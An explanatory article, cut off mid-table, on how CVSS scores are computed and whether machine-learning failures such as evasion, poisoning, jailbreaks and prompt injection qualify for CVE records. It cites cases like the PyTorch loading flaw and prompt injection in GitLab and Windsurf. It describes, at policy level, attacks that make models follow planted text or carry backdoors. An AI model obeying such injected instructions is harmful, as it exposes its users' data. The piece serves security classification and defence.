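# CVSS Scoring of Machine Learning Vulnerabilities and Its AI-Specific Extensions

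## How CVSS turns a software flaw into a score

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is an open standard for rating the severity of flaws in software, hardware and firmware on a scale from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US non-profit that serves computer security incident response teams worldwide, owns and updates it. An analyst describes a flaw by picking one value for each of a fixed set of metrics, such as how close to the target an attacker must be, and a published method turns those choices into a score. Vendors publish the score in their security advisories, and the teams that run the software use it to decide what to patch first.

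The scale dates from 2004, and some compliance rules now use its scores. For example, according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 User Guide*, the payment card industry's data security standard requires merchants that process credit cards to show that none of their systems has a vulnerability scoring 4.0 or higher. Versions 3.1 (2019) and 4.0 (November 2023) are both in use, and many public records include a score under each.

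Both versions were developed around mistakes in code. A trained model can fail even when its code runs as written. For example, a few altered pixels can make an image classifier misclassify a scan, or a sentence hidden in a web page can make an AI assistant send out its user's files. Such failures often occur on only some attempts, and it isn't obvious which CVSS values describe them. Two adaptations that start from the ordinary CVSS metrics are relevant to this problem. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, wrote a rubric for scoring flaws in medical devices. OWASP, a software security foundation, publishes the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which adds an uplift for agent capabilities to a CVSS v4.0 score.

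### From a report to a public record

A flaw usually enters the system when a researcher reports it to the vendor or to a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation authorised to assign Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) identifiers within an agreed scope. The CNA reserves an identifier and later publishes a CVE record, a public entry for one known vulnerability in a product. Besides the description, the CNA normally adds a class from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's catalogue of the kinds of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities, and a CVSS vector, the string that lists the value chosen for each metric. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsors the CVE Program, and O'Flaherty's *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (2026) covers the agency's new framework for it.

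Published records then go to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Until 15 April 2026, its staff aimed to analyse every record, adding a list of affected products and their own severity score even where the CNA had already supplied one. They now give priority to records that meet certain criteria and no longer routinely score a flaw that the CNA has scored. NIST (2026) made the change because CVE submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025 and its staff could not clear the backlog, even though they processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. Disclosures for 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November (Abdullahi, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, 2026), and NIST has asked for public input on modernising the database (Poireault, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*, 2026).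 For now, the score on a new record is more often the CNA's alone than it was before the change, and many CNAs are the vendors of the affected products.

A flaw in PyTorch, a widely used open-source library for building and running neural networks, illustrates the chain. PyTorch saves models to files and reads them back with its `torch.load` function. The files rely on pickle, Python's built-in way of storing objects. A pickle file can contain instructions that run on loading, so opening a stranger's model can run code the stranger wrote. PyTorch therefore offered a restricted mode, `weights_only=True`, which was supposed to load the model's numbers and little else. The researcher Ji'an Zhou found that an attacker could run commands even in this mode. In an advisory reproduced in Docker's *CVE-2025-32434*, Zhou notes that people had been using the mode because the documentation treated it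 as safe.

GitHub, acting as the CNA, reserved the identifier on 8 April 2025 and published the record ten days later, according to the CVE Program's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025). The record lists the flaw as CWE-502 (deserialization of untrusted data) and every version before 2.6.0 as affected, and it includes a CVSS v4.0 vector with a score of 9.3. Eighteen minutes after publication, CISA added three judgements: no known exploitation, an attack that can be automated, and total technical impact. These are inputs to Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a decision tree that outputs an action instead of a number.

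### The version 3.1 formula

Version 3.1 has eight base metrics, which cover the properties of a flaw that stay constant over time and across users. The definitions below condense FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document*, and the weights are the constants in the formula.

| Base metric | What it covers | Values and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | How remote from the target an attacker can be | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 |
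| Attack Complexity (AC) | Conditions beyond the attacker's control that must hold | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | Access rights the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 (0.68 and 0.5 for Low and High if Scope is Changed) |
| User Interaction (UI) | Whether someone other than the attacker must take part | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the harm crosses into components under a different security authority | Unchanged or Changed (selects the formula) |
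| Confidentiality (C) | Disclosure of information to people without authorisation | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Integrity (I) | Loss of the trustworthiness of information | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Availability (A) | Loss of the component itself, such as a web service that stops responding | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

The first four are the exploitability metrics, and the last three are the impact metrics. Attack Complexity is Low if an attacker "can expect repeatable success". It is High if the attacker must first put in measurable effort, for instance by collecting details of the target's configuration, repeating the attack until it wins a race between two processes, or getting onto the network path between victim and server.

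The calculation starts by combining the three impact weights into an impact sub-score (ISS):

$$\text{ISS} = 1 - (1 - C)(1 - I)(1 - A)$$

If Scope is Unchanged, the rest is short:

$$\text{Impact} = 6.42 \times \text{ISS}$$

$$\text{Exploitability} = 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI$$

$$\text{Base score} = \text{Roundup}(\min(\text{Impact} + \text{Exploitability},\ 10))$$

Roundup goes up to the next tenth, so 4.02 becomes 4.1. If Impact is zero or less, the base score is 0. If Scope is Changed, the Impact line becomes

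$$\text{Impact} = 7.52(\text{ISS} - 0.029) - 3.25(\text{ISS} - 0.02)^{15}$$

and the sum of Impact and Exploitability gets a further factor of 1.08 before the cap at 10.

Tenable's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) gives the PyTorch flaw a version 3 vector that opens with AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N for the exploitability metrics, continues with S:U for an unchanged scope, and ends with C:H/I:H/A:H for the impacts. This is the standard full compromise: anyone on the internet can carry out the attack, at will, with no account and no help from a user, and comes away with everything. By hand:

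- ISS = 1 − (1 − 0.56)³ = 1 − 0.0852 = 0.9148
- Impact = 6.42 × 0.9148 = 5.873
- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887
- Sum = 9.760, which rounds up to 9.8

FIRST rates scores of 0.1 to 3.9 as Low, 4.0 to 6.9 as Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as High, and 9.0 to 10.0 as Critical, so this flaw is Critical. Attack Complexity has no setting between Low and High, and changing it from Low to High cuts Exploitability to 2.221 and the score to 8.1, which is rated High. The impact metrics combine differently because the losses overlap. One High impact contributes 3.60 points and all three together contribute 5.87, so the second and third add much less than the first.

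These constants come from expert judgments of severity rather than direct measurement. Members of the CVSS special interest group, the volunteers who maintain the standard, assigned metric values to real vulnerabilities and sorted the vulnerabilities into severity bands. They then worked with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche to tune the formula until its output matched the bands. FIRST accepted a deviation of up to 0.5, so a combination the group considered High may score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3. Critics have also questioned whether the arithmetic makes sense at all.

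### What version 4.0 changed

The change that matters most for machine learning is that version 4.0 splits Attack Complexity in two. Version 3.1 rated Attack Complexity as High both when an attacker had to defeat address space randomisation (a defence that shuffles where a program keeps things in memory) and when an attacker only had to repeat an attempt until it won a race condition. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) calls the first objectively much harder and objects that both conditions incurred the same "penalty". Version 4.0 therefore keeps Attack Complexity for defences that the attacker must actively evade and for secrets specific to the target. A new metric, Attack Requirements (AT), covers conditions that arise naturally from how the target runs. Its value is Present if the attack depends on such conditions and None if the attack works against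 all or most instances of the flaw.

User Interaction now has three values. None still means that nobody but the attacker takes part. Passive covers involuntary acts, such as viewing a web page where an attacker has planted malicious content. Active covers deliberate acts, such as importing a file in a particular way or clicking through a security warning.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the version 4.0 specification, removes the Scope metric. Analysts instead rate the impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability twice, once for the vulnerable system, which contains the flaw, and once for any subsequent system, which is harmed through it. The specification sets the boundary around a "system of interest", which is computing logic with one coherent function and one set of security policies. A database that serves only a smart speaker is therefore part of the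 speaker. If an attacker escapes from a virtual machine and reads files on the host computer, the host is a subsequent system. But a malicious document that takes over a simple PDF reader and damages other files on the same computer does not affect a subsequent system, because the reader has no separate security domain.

The formula has gone too, and a lookup table replaces it. Counting the threat and environmental metrics, version 4.0 allows about 15 million different vectors, far too many for anyone to rank one by one. The special interest group sorted them into 270 sets of comparable severity, which it named MacroVectors. It did this by combining metrics into subgroups with a few levels each:

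- attack vector, privileges and user interaction: 3 levels
- attack complexity and attack requirements: 2 levels
- impacts on the vulnerable system, together with how much the user's organisation needs each property: 5 levels
- impacts on subsequent systems: 3 levels
- exploit maturity: 3 levels

Multiplying the levels gives 270 sets. Experts compared the sets in pairs and said which was worse, and the group ran the results through Elo, the algorithm that ranks chess players from their game results. To keep the old severity bands, five of the group's thirty-odd members marked where Critical, High and Medium should end, and the group averaged their answers. A clustering step then fitted the ranked sets to the scores available within each band.

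To score a vector, a calculator finds the set it belongs to, called its MacroVector, and looks up that set's score in the table. The most severe vector in the set keeps that score. For a milder vector, the calculator counts the steps down from the top within each subgroup, takes the matching proportion of the gap to the next set below, and subtracts the average of these amounts. Subgroups with no set below are left out of the average. GitHub's vector for the PyTorch flaw is at the top of every subgroup except the one for subsequent systems, where it is at the lowest level and so loses nothing, which means its score of 9.3 is the table entry.

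FIRST split attack complexity into two metrics, but the same rules preserve the equal penalty that motivated the change. Attack complexity and attack requirements share a subgroup with two levels. Vectors with Low complexity and no requirements fall into the upper level, and all others fall into the lower one, where the score is not reduced any further. A flaw that requires defeating a defence, one that requires winning a race condition, and one that requires both therefore get the same score if their other metrics match, even though their vectors differ.

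#### Threat, environmental and supplemental metrics

Beyond the base metrics, version 4.0 has one threat metric, Exploit Maturity. Its value is Attacked if someone has reported attacks or if tools that simplify them exist, Proof-of-Concept if only demonstration code is public, and Unreported if neither is known. Leaving it blank gives the same score as Attacked, the worst case, so threat information can only lower the base score.

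The organisation that runs the software sets the environmental metrics. It can rate how much it depends on the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability, with any rating left blank treated as High. It can also override any base metric to fit its own setup. FIRST gives the example of a flaw in the MySQL database with a base score of 5.1. If the database is on a secure network that can't be reached from the internet, an analyst may change the attack vector from Network to Adjacent, which lowers the score to 4.9.

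FIRST also introduced labels for these combinations, because a score alone doesn't show which metrics produced it. CVSS-B uses only base metrics, CVSS-BT uses base and threat metrics, CVSS-BE uses base and environmental metrics, and CVSS-BTE uses all three. Vendors and the NVD typically publish only CVSS-B.

Supplemental metrics give context and never change the score. There are six:

- Safety: whether exploitation could predictably injure someone
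- Automatable: whether an attacker can automate the attack across many targets
- Recovery: whether the system recovers by itself, needs a person, or cannot recover
- Value Density: how much an attacker gains from one successful attack
- Vulnerability Response Effort: how hard it is for users to respond
- Provider Urgency: the vendor's own colour-coded rating

Safety also appears among the environmental metrics, where it affects the score. An organisation can set the integrity or availability impact on subsequent systems to Safety, a value above High, if exploitation could predictably cause a consequence ranked marginal or worse under IEC 61508. This international standard for the safety of electronic control systems ranks consequences as negligible (minor injuries at worst), marginal (major injuries), critical (one death) or catastrophic (several deaths). Only the Safety value reaches the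 top level of the subgroup for subsequent systems, and it is not available in the base metrics. A manufacturer can flag a danger to patients in the supplemental group, but the score does not change until a hospital rescores the flaw.

FIRST lets others extend CVSS within limits. An extension may not alter existing formulas, constants or definitions. New metrics must go into a new group with its own name. Any resulting score must come from adjusting the CVSS score and stay between 0.0 and 10.0. The special interest group advises on proposals but does not officially approve them.

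### Severity, risk and the reasonable worst case

CVSS measures severity, meaning how bad a flaw is in itself. Risk also depends on whether anyone is attacking the flaw, whether the system is exposed, and what the owner stands to lose. FIRST's guide to version 3.1 warns against using the base score alone to assess risk. FIRST added the warning because people had been using base scores as risk ratings. Its guide to version 4.0 repeats the warning but says that a CVSS-BTE score comes much closer to risk.

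The PyTorch flaw has a CVSS score of 9.3, although CISA knew of no exploitation on the day of publication. The Docker page lists an Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimate of 0.00225, or about a 0.2% chance that attackers will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. The CVSS score is still high because it measures severity, and an attack that gives someone control of the whole machine is severe however few people attempt it.

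The second convention is that analysts set the base score for a reasonable worst case. They assume that the attacker knows the target well, including its default defences, and that the target has any reasonable configuration the attack needs. A library runs only when another program calls it, so analysts must also make an assumption about that program. In FIRST's example, programs that accept pictures from strangers over a network would plausibly use an image conversion library, so the analyst should choose Network as the attack vector and write the assumption down. A product that uses the library only on local files gets its own, lower score.

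"Reasonable" also limits how far an analyst may follow the consequences. If a crafted request makes a web server reveal its administrator's password, the attacker could take over the machine only if there is somewhere to log in, which the analyst doesn't know. Under the version 3.1 guide, the analyst therefore counts only the loss of confidentiality, which gives a score of 7.5. If a user who is already logged in to the machine obtains the same password, the analyst can safely assume a takeover and rates all three impacts High.

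The library rule explains most of GitHub's vector for PyTorch. Some services automatically load model files that strangers upload, and for those services the right values are Network for Attack Vector and None for User Interaction. Cybersecurity Help's *#VU109603 Deserialization of Untrusted Data in PyTorch* (2025) instead assumes that the attacker has to trick a victim, and sets User Interaction to Active. Under the version 3.1 formula, requiring user interaction lowers the score from 9.8 to 8.8. An analyst who also set Attack Vector to Local, as FIRST normally recommends for malicious documents, would get 7.8.

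The two-point spread in scores for this one flaw comes entirely from different assumptions about who calls `torch.load` and what they load with it. The CVSS definitions apply without stretching, because the attacker's commands either run or don't, and if they run, they cause the usual losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Although the flaw is in machine learning software, it is an ordinary code flaw, and PyTorch 2.6.0 fixed it.

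### Attacks on the model itself

Other attacks go through what a model has learned, and leave no faulty function to replace. FIRST's version 3.1 glossary defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw in the "functional behavior" of a software or hardware component that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Read literally, that could take in a trained model, though CNAs decide in practice which failures receive a CVE record. Six kinds of attack come up most often:

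- Evasion: an attacker alters an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output.
- Poisoning: an attacker plants or changes training data so that the finished model misbehaves, sometimes only when a chosen trigger appears.
- Model extraction: an attacker sends a model many queries and uses the answers to build a working copy.
- Membership inference: an attacker works out from a model's outputs whether a particular record, such as one patient's file, was in its training data.
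- Jailbreak: a user writes a prompt that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse.
- Prompt injection: an attacker places text where a language model will read it as data, and the model follows it as instructions.

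## When a model's failure counts as a vulnerability

A model's failure normally gets an official CVSS score only after a CNA has accepted it as a vulnerability and published a CVE record. CNAs decide this under rules that the CVE Program last revised in August 2026. The rules clearly cover some failures of AI products but leave a lot of room for argument about others, and companies have argued both for and against treating those as vulnerabilities.

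### The definition and the rules around it

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability in two clauses. The first covers weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, "causing a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability". The second is broader, covering any conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". The difference matters for trained models because their failures often break a policy, such as a requirement that a filter stop spam, without any obvious loss of data or service.

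Several of the more specific rules bear on AI:

- A CNA must not accept or refuse a case solely because of the type of technology. Artificial intelligence and machine learning are among the examples given.
- Behaviour with no security impact should not count. Security impacts include more access for an attacker, less availability of the target, and other breaches of security policy.
- A way around "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques" should not count, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability.
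- General-purpose malicious code must not count, but a product that someone has modified to become malicious may.
- CNAs should assign an identifier whether or not a fix exists.
- A CNA that cannot reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort should assign an identifier anyway.

The product's supplier often decides first, because it is often the CNA with the most appropriate scope, and that CNA has a right of first refusal. If a supplier decides its product has a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree. If the first CNA declines to assign an identifier for a publicly disclosed flaw, or doesn't answer within 72 hours, the decision goes to a Root, an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs. The Root can direct another CNA to assign one.

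A supplier's refusal can therefore be overturned, but only if someone contests it. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 7 January, one vendor did not at first regard a reported issue as a vulnerability. A second CNA opened a dispute on the researcher's behalf and eventually published the record itself. Some participants stressed that such decisions can be ambiguous when the guidance doesn't clearly cover the situation.

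### Five cases under the rules

Unsafe model loading is easy to classify as a vulnerability. The PyTorch flaw let an untrusted file run commands in a mode documented as safe, so it broke an explicit promise and caused every kind of loss in the definition. The CVE record belongs to PyTorch, not to the model files that exploit the flaw, because those files are malicious code. The case for a record is weaker if a loader's documentation has always warned that it will run any code in the file, because CNAs may decide that a well-documented and widely known default is not a vulnerability.

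Prompt injection in an application also readily qualifies. The CWE catalogue's class for it, CWE-1427, covers products that build prompts from outside text so that the model fails to distinguish users' input from the developer's directives. CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists CVE records in this class. One concerns GitLab, a platform for hosting code, where an attacker could use prompt injection to read a private issue (an entry in a project's tracker). GitLab scored it 6.4. Another concerns the coding tool Windsurf, which appended file names to the user's prompt, so an attacker could insert instructions by naming a file. Both attacks go through a model, but they violate the application's policies that private issues stay private and that file names aren't treated as instructions. GitLab could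 also fix its flaw, and the CVE record lists the releases that users should install.

When several products are vulnerable because they all use another product's functionality, the rule for assigning records depends on whether that functionality can be used securely. If it can, each vulnerable product must get its own record. Otherwise, a single record must cover them all. CNAs that don't know whether a secure way exists should assign separate records. CNAs have given GitLab, Windsurf and several Salesforce tools separate records. They may believe that an application can use a language model securely, or they may not know.

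Jailbreaks are harder to classify as vulnerabilities. A jailbreak violates the developer's policy that the model should refuse certain requests, but the policy has to be a *security* policy, and a user who gets a model to explain a crime hasn't gained access to anyone's data or taken a service down. Refusal training also resembles the imperfect safeguards whose bypass should not count, although the rule mentions only detection and exploit mitigation. A CNA could argue for a CVE record if the jailbreak exposes another customer's data, or if it works so reliably that the safeguard looks fundamentally ineffective. The developer could also settle the matter by calling the jailbreak a vulnerability, since other CNAs should then agree. In practice, this leaves most of the decision to the developer.

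Many of these models run only on the developer's servers and change without notice, but this is less of an obstacle. A record can identify the affected product by date instead of version number, and the CVE Program has a tag for products offered only as hosted services.

Whether an evasion attack counts as a vulnerability depends on what the classifier is for. If an altered photo makes an album app label a dog as a cat, the rules exclude it because there is no security impact. If an altered file gets past a malware detector, the attacker has defeated a security product, but the rule on imperfect detection leads to a refusal unless the detector is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific implementation flaw. The makers of security classifiers therefore have the clearest grounds for refusing a record, even though their customers have the most to lose from evasion. A face-recognition lock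 is a better candidate because a wrong answer lets the attacker in, and an authentication check is hard to describe as a detection technique.

If an attacker backdoors the weights of a well-known model and the altered copy reaches users, the rules allow a CNA to treat the copy as a product modified to become malicious, but don't require it. A model that an attacker trained from scratch as bait looks more like ordinary malicious code, which CNAs must exclude. It is also unclear whether a poisoned dataset counts as a product.

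### NVIDIA's argument against CVEs for models

CNAs should almost never assign a CVE to a model, according to NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, a post on the chip maker's developer site. The argument has four premises:

1. A CVE is for a weakness in a product that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability.
2. A model is a static file of numbers. Software loads the file and uses it to compute outputs from inputs, and during an attack the model still computes them as designed.
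3. The real weakness is therefore in the surrounding software, which exposed the model without controlling access, monitoring queries or filtering outputs.
4. CVEs exist to track discrete weaknesses that someone can fix. A CVE for one model's openness to a known kind of attack would only restate that all models are open to it.

NVIDIA supports the second and third premises with an analogy to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker sends crafted queries to a database through an insecure application and extracts sensitive data one bit at a time. The database handles every query correctly, and the flaw is in the application that passed the queries on. NVIDIA applies the same reasoning to most attacks on models. In model extraction, the service exposed too much information, for instance by returning logits, the raw scores behind a model's answer. In membership inference, the attacker exploits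 models' overfitting to their training data, and the operator should respond with query monitoring or with differential privacy, a method that limits what outputs can reveal about any one record. In evasion attacks and jailbreaks, the application failed to detect or limit hostile inputs.

Whether a model's failure counts as a vulnerability depends on two questions. The first is whether the model has failed its intended inference function in a way that violates a security property. The second is whether the issue is unique to that model, so that a CVE identifier would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA answers no to both in almost all cases.

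NVIDIA makes one exception, for deliberate poisoning. An attacker who plants a backdoor during training produces a particular set of weights with a reproducible fault, which people can identify and track. NVIDIA accepts that such a model may warrant a CVE, but thinks that checking the origin and authenticity of data and weights is often a better remedy.

The first test depends on the word "intended". A successful evasion attack makes a spam classifier fail if the classifier is supposed to separate spam from other mail, but not if it is only supposed to compute a number from an email. A program with a buffer overflow also executes its compiled code exactly, but people still consider it vulnerable. The second clause of the CVE definition covers behaviour that allows someone to violate a security policy, which can include behaviour that follows from the design.

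Language models also differ from databases in a way that weakens NVIDIA's analogy. A web developer can prevent most SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately. A language model receives instructions and data as one run of text, and the application has no equally dependable way to keep them apart. The application can limit the damage by restricting what the model can do, but part of the weakness stays in the model.

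NVIDIA's second test is stricter than the CVE Program's rules, which require neither uniqueness nor a fix. The rules include examples of weaknesses shared by many products, such as CVE-2004-2761, which concerns the MD5 hash algorithm. Advances in computing power made MD5 insecure for everyone who relied on it.

NVIDIA has a good point about usefulness, however. A record stating that an image classifier is open to adversarial inputs would give its users no patch to install and no safer version to choose. A CNA could write the same record for nearly every other classifier, and security teams already have far more records than they can handle.

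### Two cases from 2020

CVE-2019-20634 is the best-known record for an attack on a classifier. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) describes a flaw in Proofpoint Email Protection, which filters email for organisations. The product wrote its spam scores into email headers. An attacker could collect these scores, train a copycat model on them, and study the copy to learn how to write malicious emails that the real filter would score favourably. The attack combines model extraction with evasion. NIST filed it under CWE-697, incorrect comparison, a category that fits this kind of attack poorly.

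In its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), Proofpoint disputed how far the attack reached. It noted that the attack relied on bounce messages. If a customer's mail system returned messages sent to invalid addresses, the sender could read the scores in the returned headers. Proofpoint recommended a setting that stops such bounces and said customers could also remove the header. It added that it updated its spam rules every five minutes, that the attack modelled only an interim score, and that most customers also used a newer engine that adjusted to each recipient in real time and was not susceptible. Still, it listed all versions of Email Protection as affected.

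Proofpoint also published its own base score of 3.7 (Low). Its version 3.1 vector has High attack complexity and only one impact, a Low loss of confidentiality, which presumably represents the leaked scores. Proofpoint set integrity to None, so a malicious email that reaches an inbox because of the attack adds nothing to the base score. Setting it to Low would raise the base score to 4.8 (Medium). INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the same 3.7.

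This record is good evidence that evasion of a classifier can get a CVE, but weaker evidence against NVIDIA's position, because it names an email product rather than a set of weights, and customers could reduce the exposure by changing how that product handled bounces and headers. NVIDIA's post describes overly detailed outputs as this kind of application flaw. The exposed scores might also satisfy today's rule on imperfect detection, since a CNA could call them a specific vulnerability in the implementation. An attacker who evaded the filter by trial and error, without leaked scores, would find it harder to get a record.

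CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, had gone further eleven days earlier. Its note VU#425163, of 19 March 2020, treats the weakness as a property of an algorithm and covers neural network classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method. Training searches for parameters that make the model's average error small, and settles for a good approximation, $\hat{\theta}$. For the resulting classifier $f(\hat{\theta}, \cdot)$, an attacker can take an input $x$ and find another input $x'$ such that

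$$|x - x'| < \epsilon, \qquad f(\hat{\theta}, x) = y, \qquad f(\hat{\theta}, x') = y'$$

Here $\epsilon$ is an arbitrary limit on the size of the change, and $y'$ is an arbitrarily different label. In the cases CERT/CC knew of, finding $x'$ took between seconds and weeks of ordinary computing time. Its examples include audio that a speech recogniser transcribes as whatever the attacker chooses, eyeglass frames that make a face recognition system identify the wrong person, and stickers on a closed road course that made a Tesla on autopilot change lanes.

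CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended ordinary layered defences around the model and adversarial training, in which developers add altered inputs to the training data. Adversarial training makes attacks much harder but doesn't guarantee that the model is safe.

In the note, CERT/CC, an established coordinator, called a learned weakness a vulnerability. The classification follows naturally from its definition of the term, which is identical to the second clause of the CVE Program's definition. But the note also illustrates NVIDIA's practical objection. Because the weakness is generic, CERT/CC notified no vendors and listed none. The page shows a base score of 0 only because CERT/CC left every CVSS metric blank, although a CVSS score of 0 ordinarily means that a flaw has no impact.

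The security company Palo Alto Networks agrees with NVIDIA that the CVE Program leaves out most model failures, but wants that to change. Its *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) criticises the program for focusing on vulnerabilities and excluding harmful artefacts such as backdoored models and poisoned datasets. The company wants AI risks to be catalogued and given identifiers within existing systems such as CVE, because security teams already use them. It also supports a US government proposal for a centre where operators of critical infrastructure would share information about AI threats.

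Palo Alto Networks somewhat overstates the exclusion, since CNAs are already allowed to assign CVEs to products that someone has turned malicious. A backdoored model is also the one case where NVIDIA would consider a CVE, so the two companies are closer than their posts suggest. Even without CVEs, a shared catalogue could help with backdoored models, because a user who knows which file is bad can delete it. For evasion, a catalogue would have the same problem as the CERT/CC note, because one entry would apply to nearly everyone.

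### The CVE AI Working Group

The CVE Program has been working on guidance of its own since 2024. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) for 21 August, an AI Working Group was trying to define "guardrails", meaning lines between what should and should not get a CVE. The group had grown out of a few extra meetings and did not yet have a charter. It was looking at four topics:

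- vulnerabilities in AI tools, which the group considered straightforward
- poor output, and whether it could ever be a vulnerability
- models used outside the field they were built for, such as a medical model applied to business
- services that change daily or more often, which makes it hard to state the affected version

Only the first topic is clearly about security. The second and third concern models that make errors without an attacker's involvement, and the rule on security impact would exclude most of these failures.

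By December 2024 the group had 30 members and had prepared a survey on which AI issues should receive CVEs. According to the CVE Program's notes for 11 December, one Board member considered the guidance urgent because outside organisations might otherwise shape the scope of CVEs in AI. The survey results were "surprisingly mixed", according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025) for 22 January, so the group was also working on basic terminology, such as the difference between a model and a system.

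During 2025 the guidance became a playbook for triaging AI-related reports and assigning CVEs to them. The group also compiled a sample of existing AI-related CVEs to support joint work with the special interest group that maintains CVSS, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025). On 1 October 2025 it presented the Board with a draft, which the minutes for that meeting describe as a document for organisations that release AI products, with a focus on unsafe model loading and prompt injection. The group emphasised that most issues arise in applications of models and not in the models themselves, which is close to NVIDIA's position. Board members discussed whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post. They also discussed the need for precise guidance on how vulnerabilities differ from weaknesses and exploits.

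The CVE Program does not appear to have published a final version since then. The August 2026 rules list six other documents that CNAs may need to consult, none of them about AI. That revision clarifies the rule on imperfect detection, which affects evasion attacks, but adds nothing specifically for models. CNAs that receive a report of a jailbreak or an evasion attack still have to rely on the general rules and their own judgement.

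In 2026 much of the CVE Program's attention to AI went to a different problem, the large number of flaws that AI systems find in ordinary software. More than 700 people registered for a July forum on the subject (CVE Program, 2026). The program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* addresses the same problem, though its name can be confusing. It lets leading AI companies become CNAs for vulnerabilities that their AI systems discover in software. They must have people validate the findings and provide reproducible evidence. They may not assign a CVE if the supplier of the affected product is itself a CNA. If it isn't, they may publish only after 72 hours and only if no other CNA has done so.

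The pilot runs for an initial six months and does not change the ordinary CNA rules. Joining does not oblige a company to publish records about jailbreaks or other failures of its own models.

### How many records concern attacks on models

*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, AISec workshop, October 2025) estimates how often such attacks reach the CVE list, based on about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025. Maugeri built a system of AI agents in which one part proposes a category for each record and another criticises the proposal. The categories were "Non-AI", "AI Supply Chain" for traditional flaws in the software around AI, and "Adversarial AI" for attacks on AI itself. The system then matched the adversarial records to NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

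Roughly 2,000 of the records (about 1.57%) were relevant to AI. About 1,340 (1.05% of all records) described supply chain flaws, and about 670 (0.52%) described adversarial ones. Two-thirds of the AI-related records therefore described traditional flaws of the kind found in PyTorch. Records with adversarial implications had become more common since 2024.

The percentages are rough because they depend on how accurately language models classified records, which often have short descriptions. They are also weak evidence of how often people attack models, since the study could count only failures that a CNA had already accepted. Maugeri found that several categories in NIST's taxonomy were underrepresented and called for more research and more detailed reporting. Refusals by CNAs may also explain part of the gap. If CNAs turn away most jailbreaks and evasion attacks, these will stay rare in the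 CVE list no matter how many researchers report them.

### What this means for scoring

A failure with no CVE record has no official score. Anyone can pick CVSS metrics for a jailbreak and calculate a score, but there is no CVE record or NVD entry to attach it to. EPSS does not cover the failure either, because it estimates the likelihood of exploitation only for CVEs. A security team that sorts its work by CVE and score will not see the failure, even if it is more dangerous than many of the flaws the team tracks.

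A CVE record doesn't guarantee a score either. CNAs must name an affected product, give the type or cause of the flaw, describe it and link to a public reference, but a severity score is optional. For example, Salesforce published several records for prompt injection in its coding tools without a CVSS vector, and CISA added scores later.

The NVD has been less likely to fill such gaps since its April 2026 change. NIST labels records that don't meet its priority criteria "Lowest Priority" and does not schedule them for immediate analysis. Its priorities include a category of critical software and, still, flaws in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. Many AI coding assistants and model-serving tools will probably fall outside these groups unless someone attacks them. NIST also moved its backlog from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category, which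 may include AI-related records from years when they were becoming more common.

Vendors also gain influence because NIST no longer routinely adds a second score. If a vendor counts only the leaked scores and leaves out the malicious email, as Proofpoint did, NIST will not routinely check that choice. Users can email NIST to request a separate score or an analysis of a low-priority record. NIST will schedule those analyses as its resources allow.

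## Attack vector, complexity, privileges and user interaction applied to models

After a CNA accepts a model failure as a vulnerability, an analyst still has to choose a value for each exploitability metric, and for attacks on models the choice is often debatable. Evasion of an online image classifier makes a useful baseline. Suppose that anyone can send the classifier an altered image over the internet, with no account and no help from a user, and that a wrong answer counts as a High loss of integrity. The version 3.1 vector then opens with AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N, like the one for the PyTorch flaw, continues with S:U and ends with C:N/I:H/A:N. Its Impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595 and its Exploitability is 3.887, and the sum of 7.482 rounds up to 7.5. Changing one metric at a time gives these scores:

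| Change to the baseline | Exploitability | Base score |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 3.887 | 7.5 |
| Attack Vector: Adjacent | 2.835 | 6.5 |
| Attack Vector: Local | 2.515 | 6.2 |
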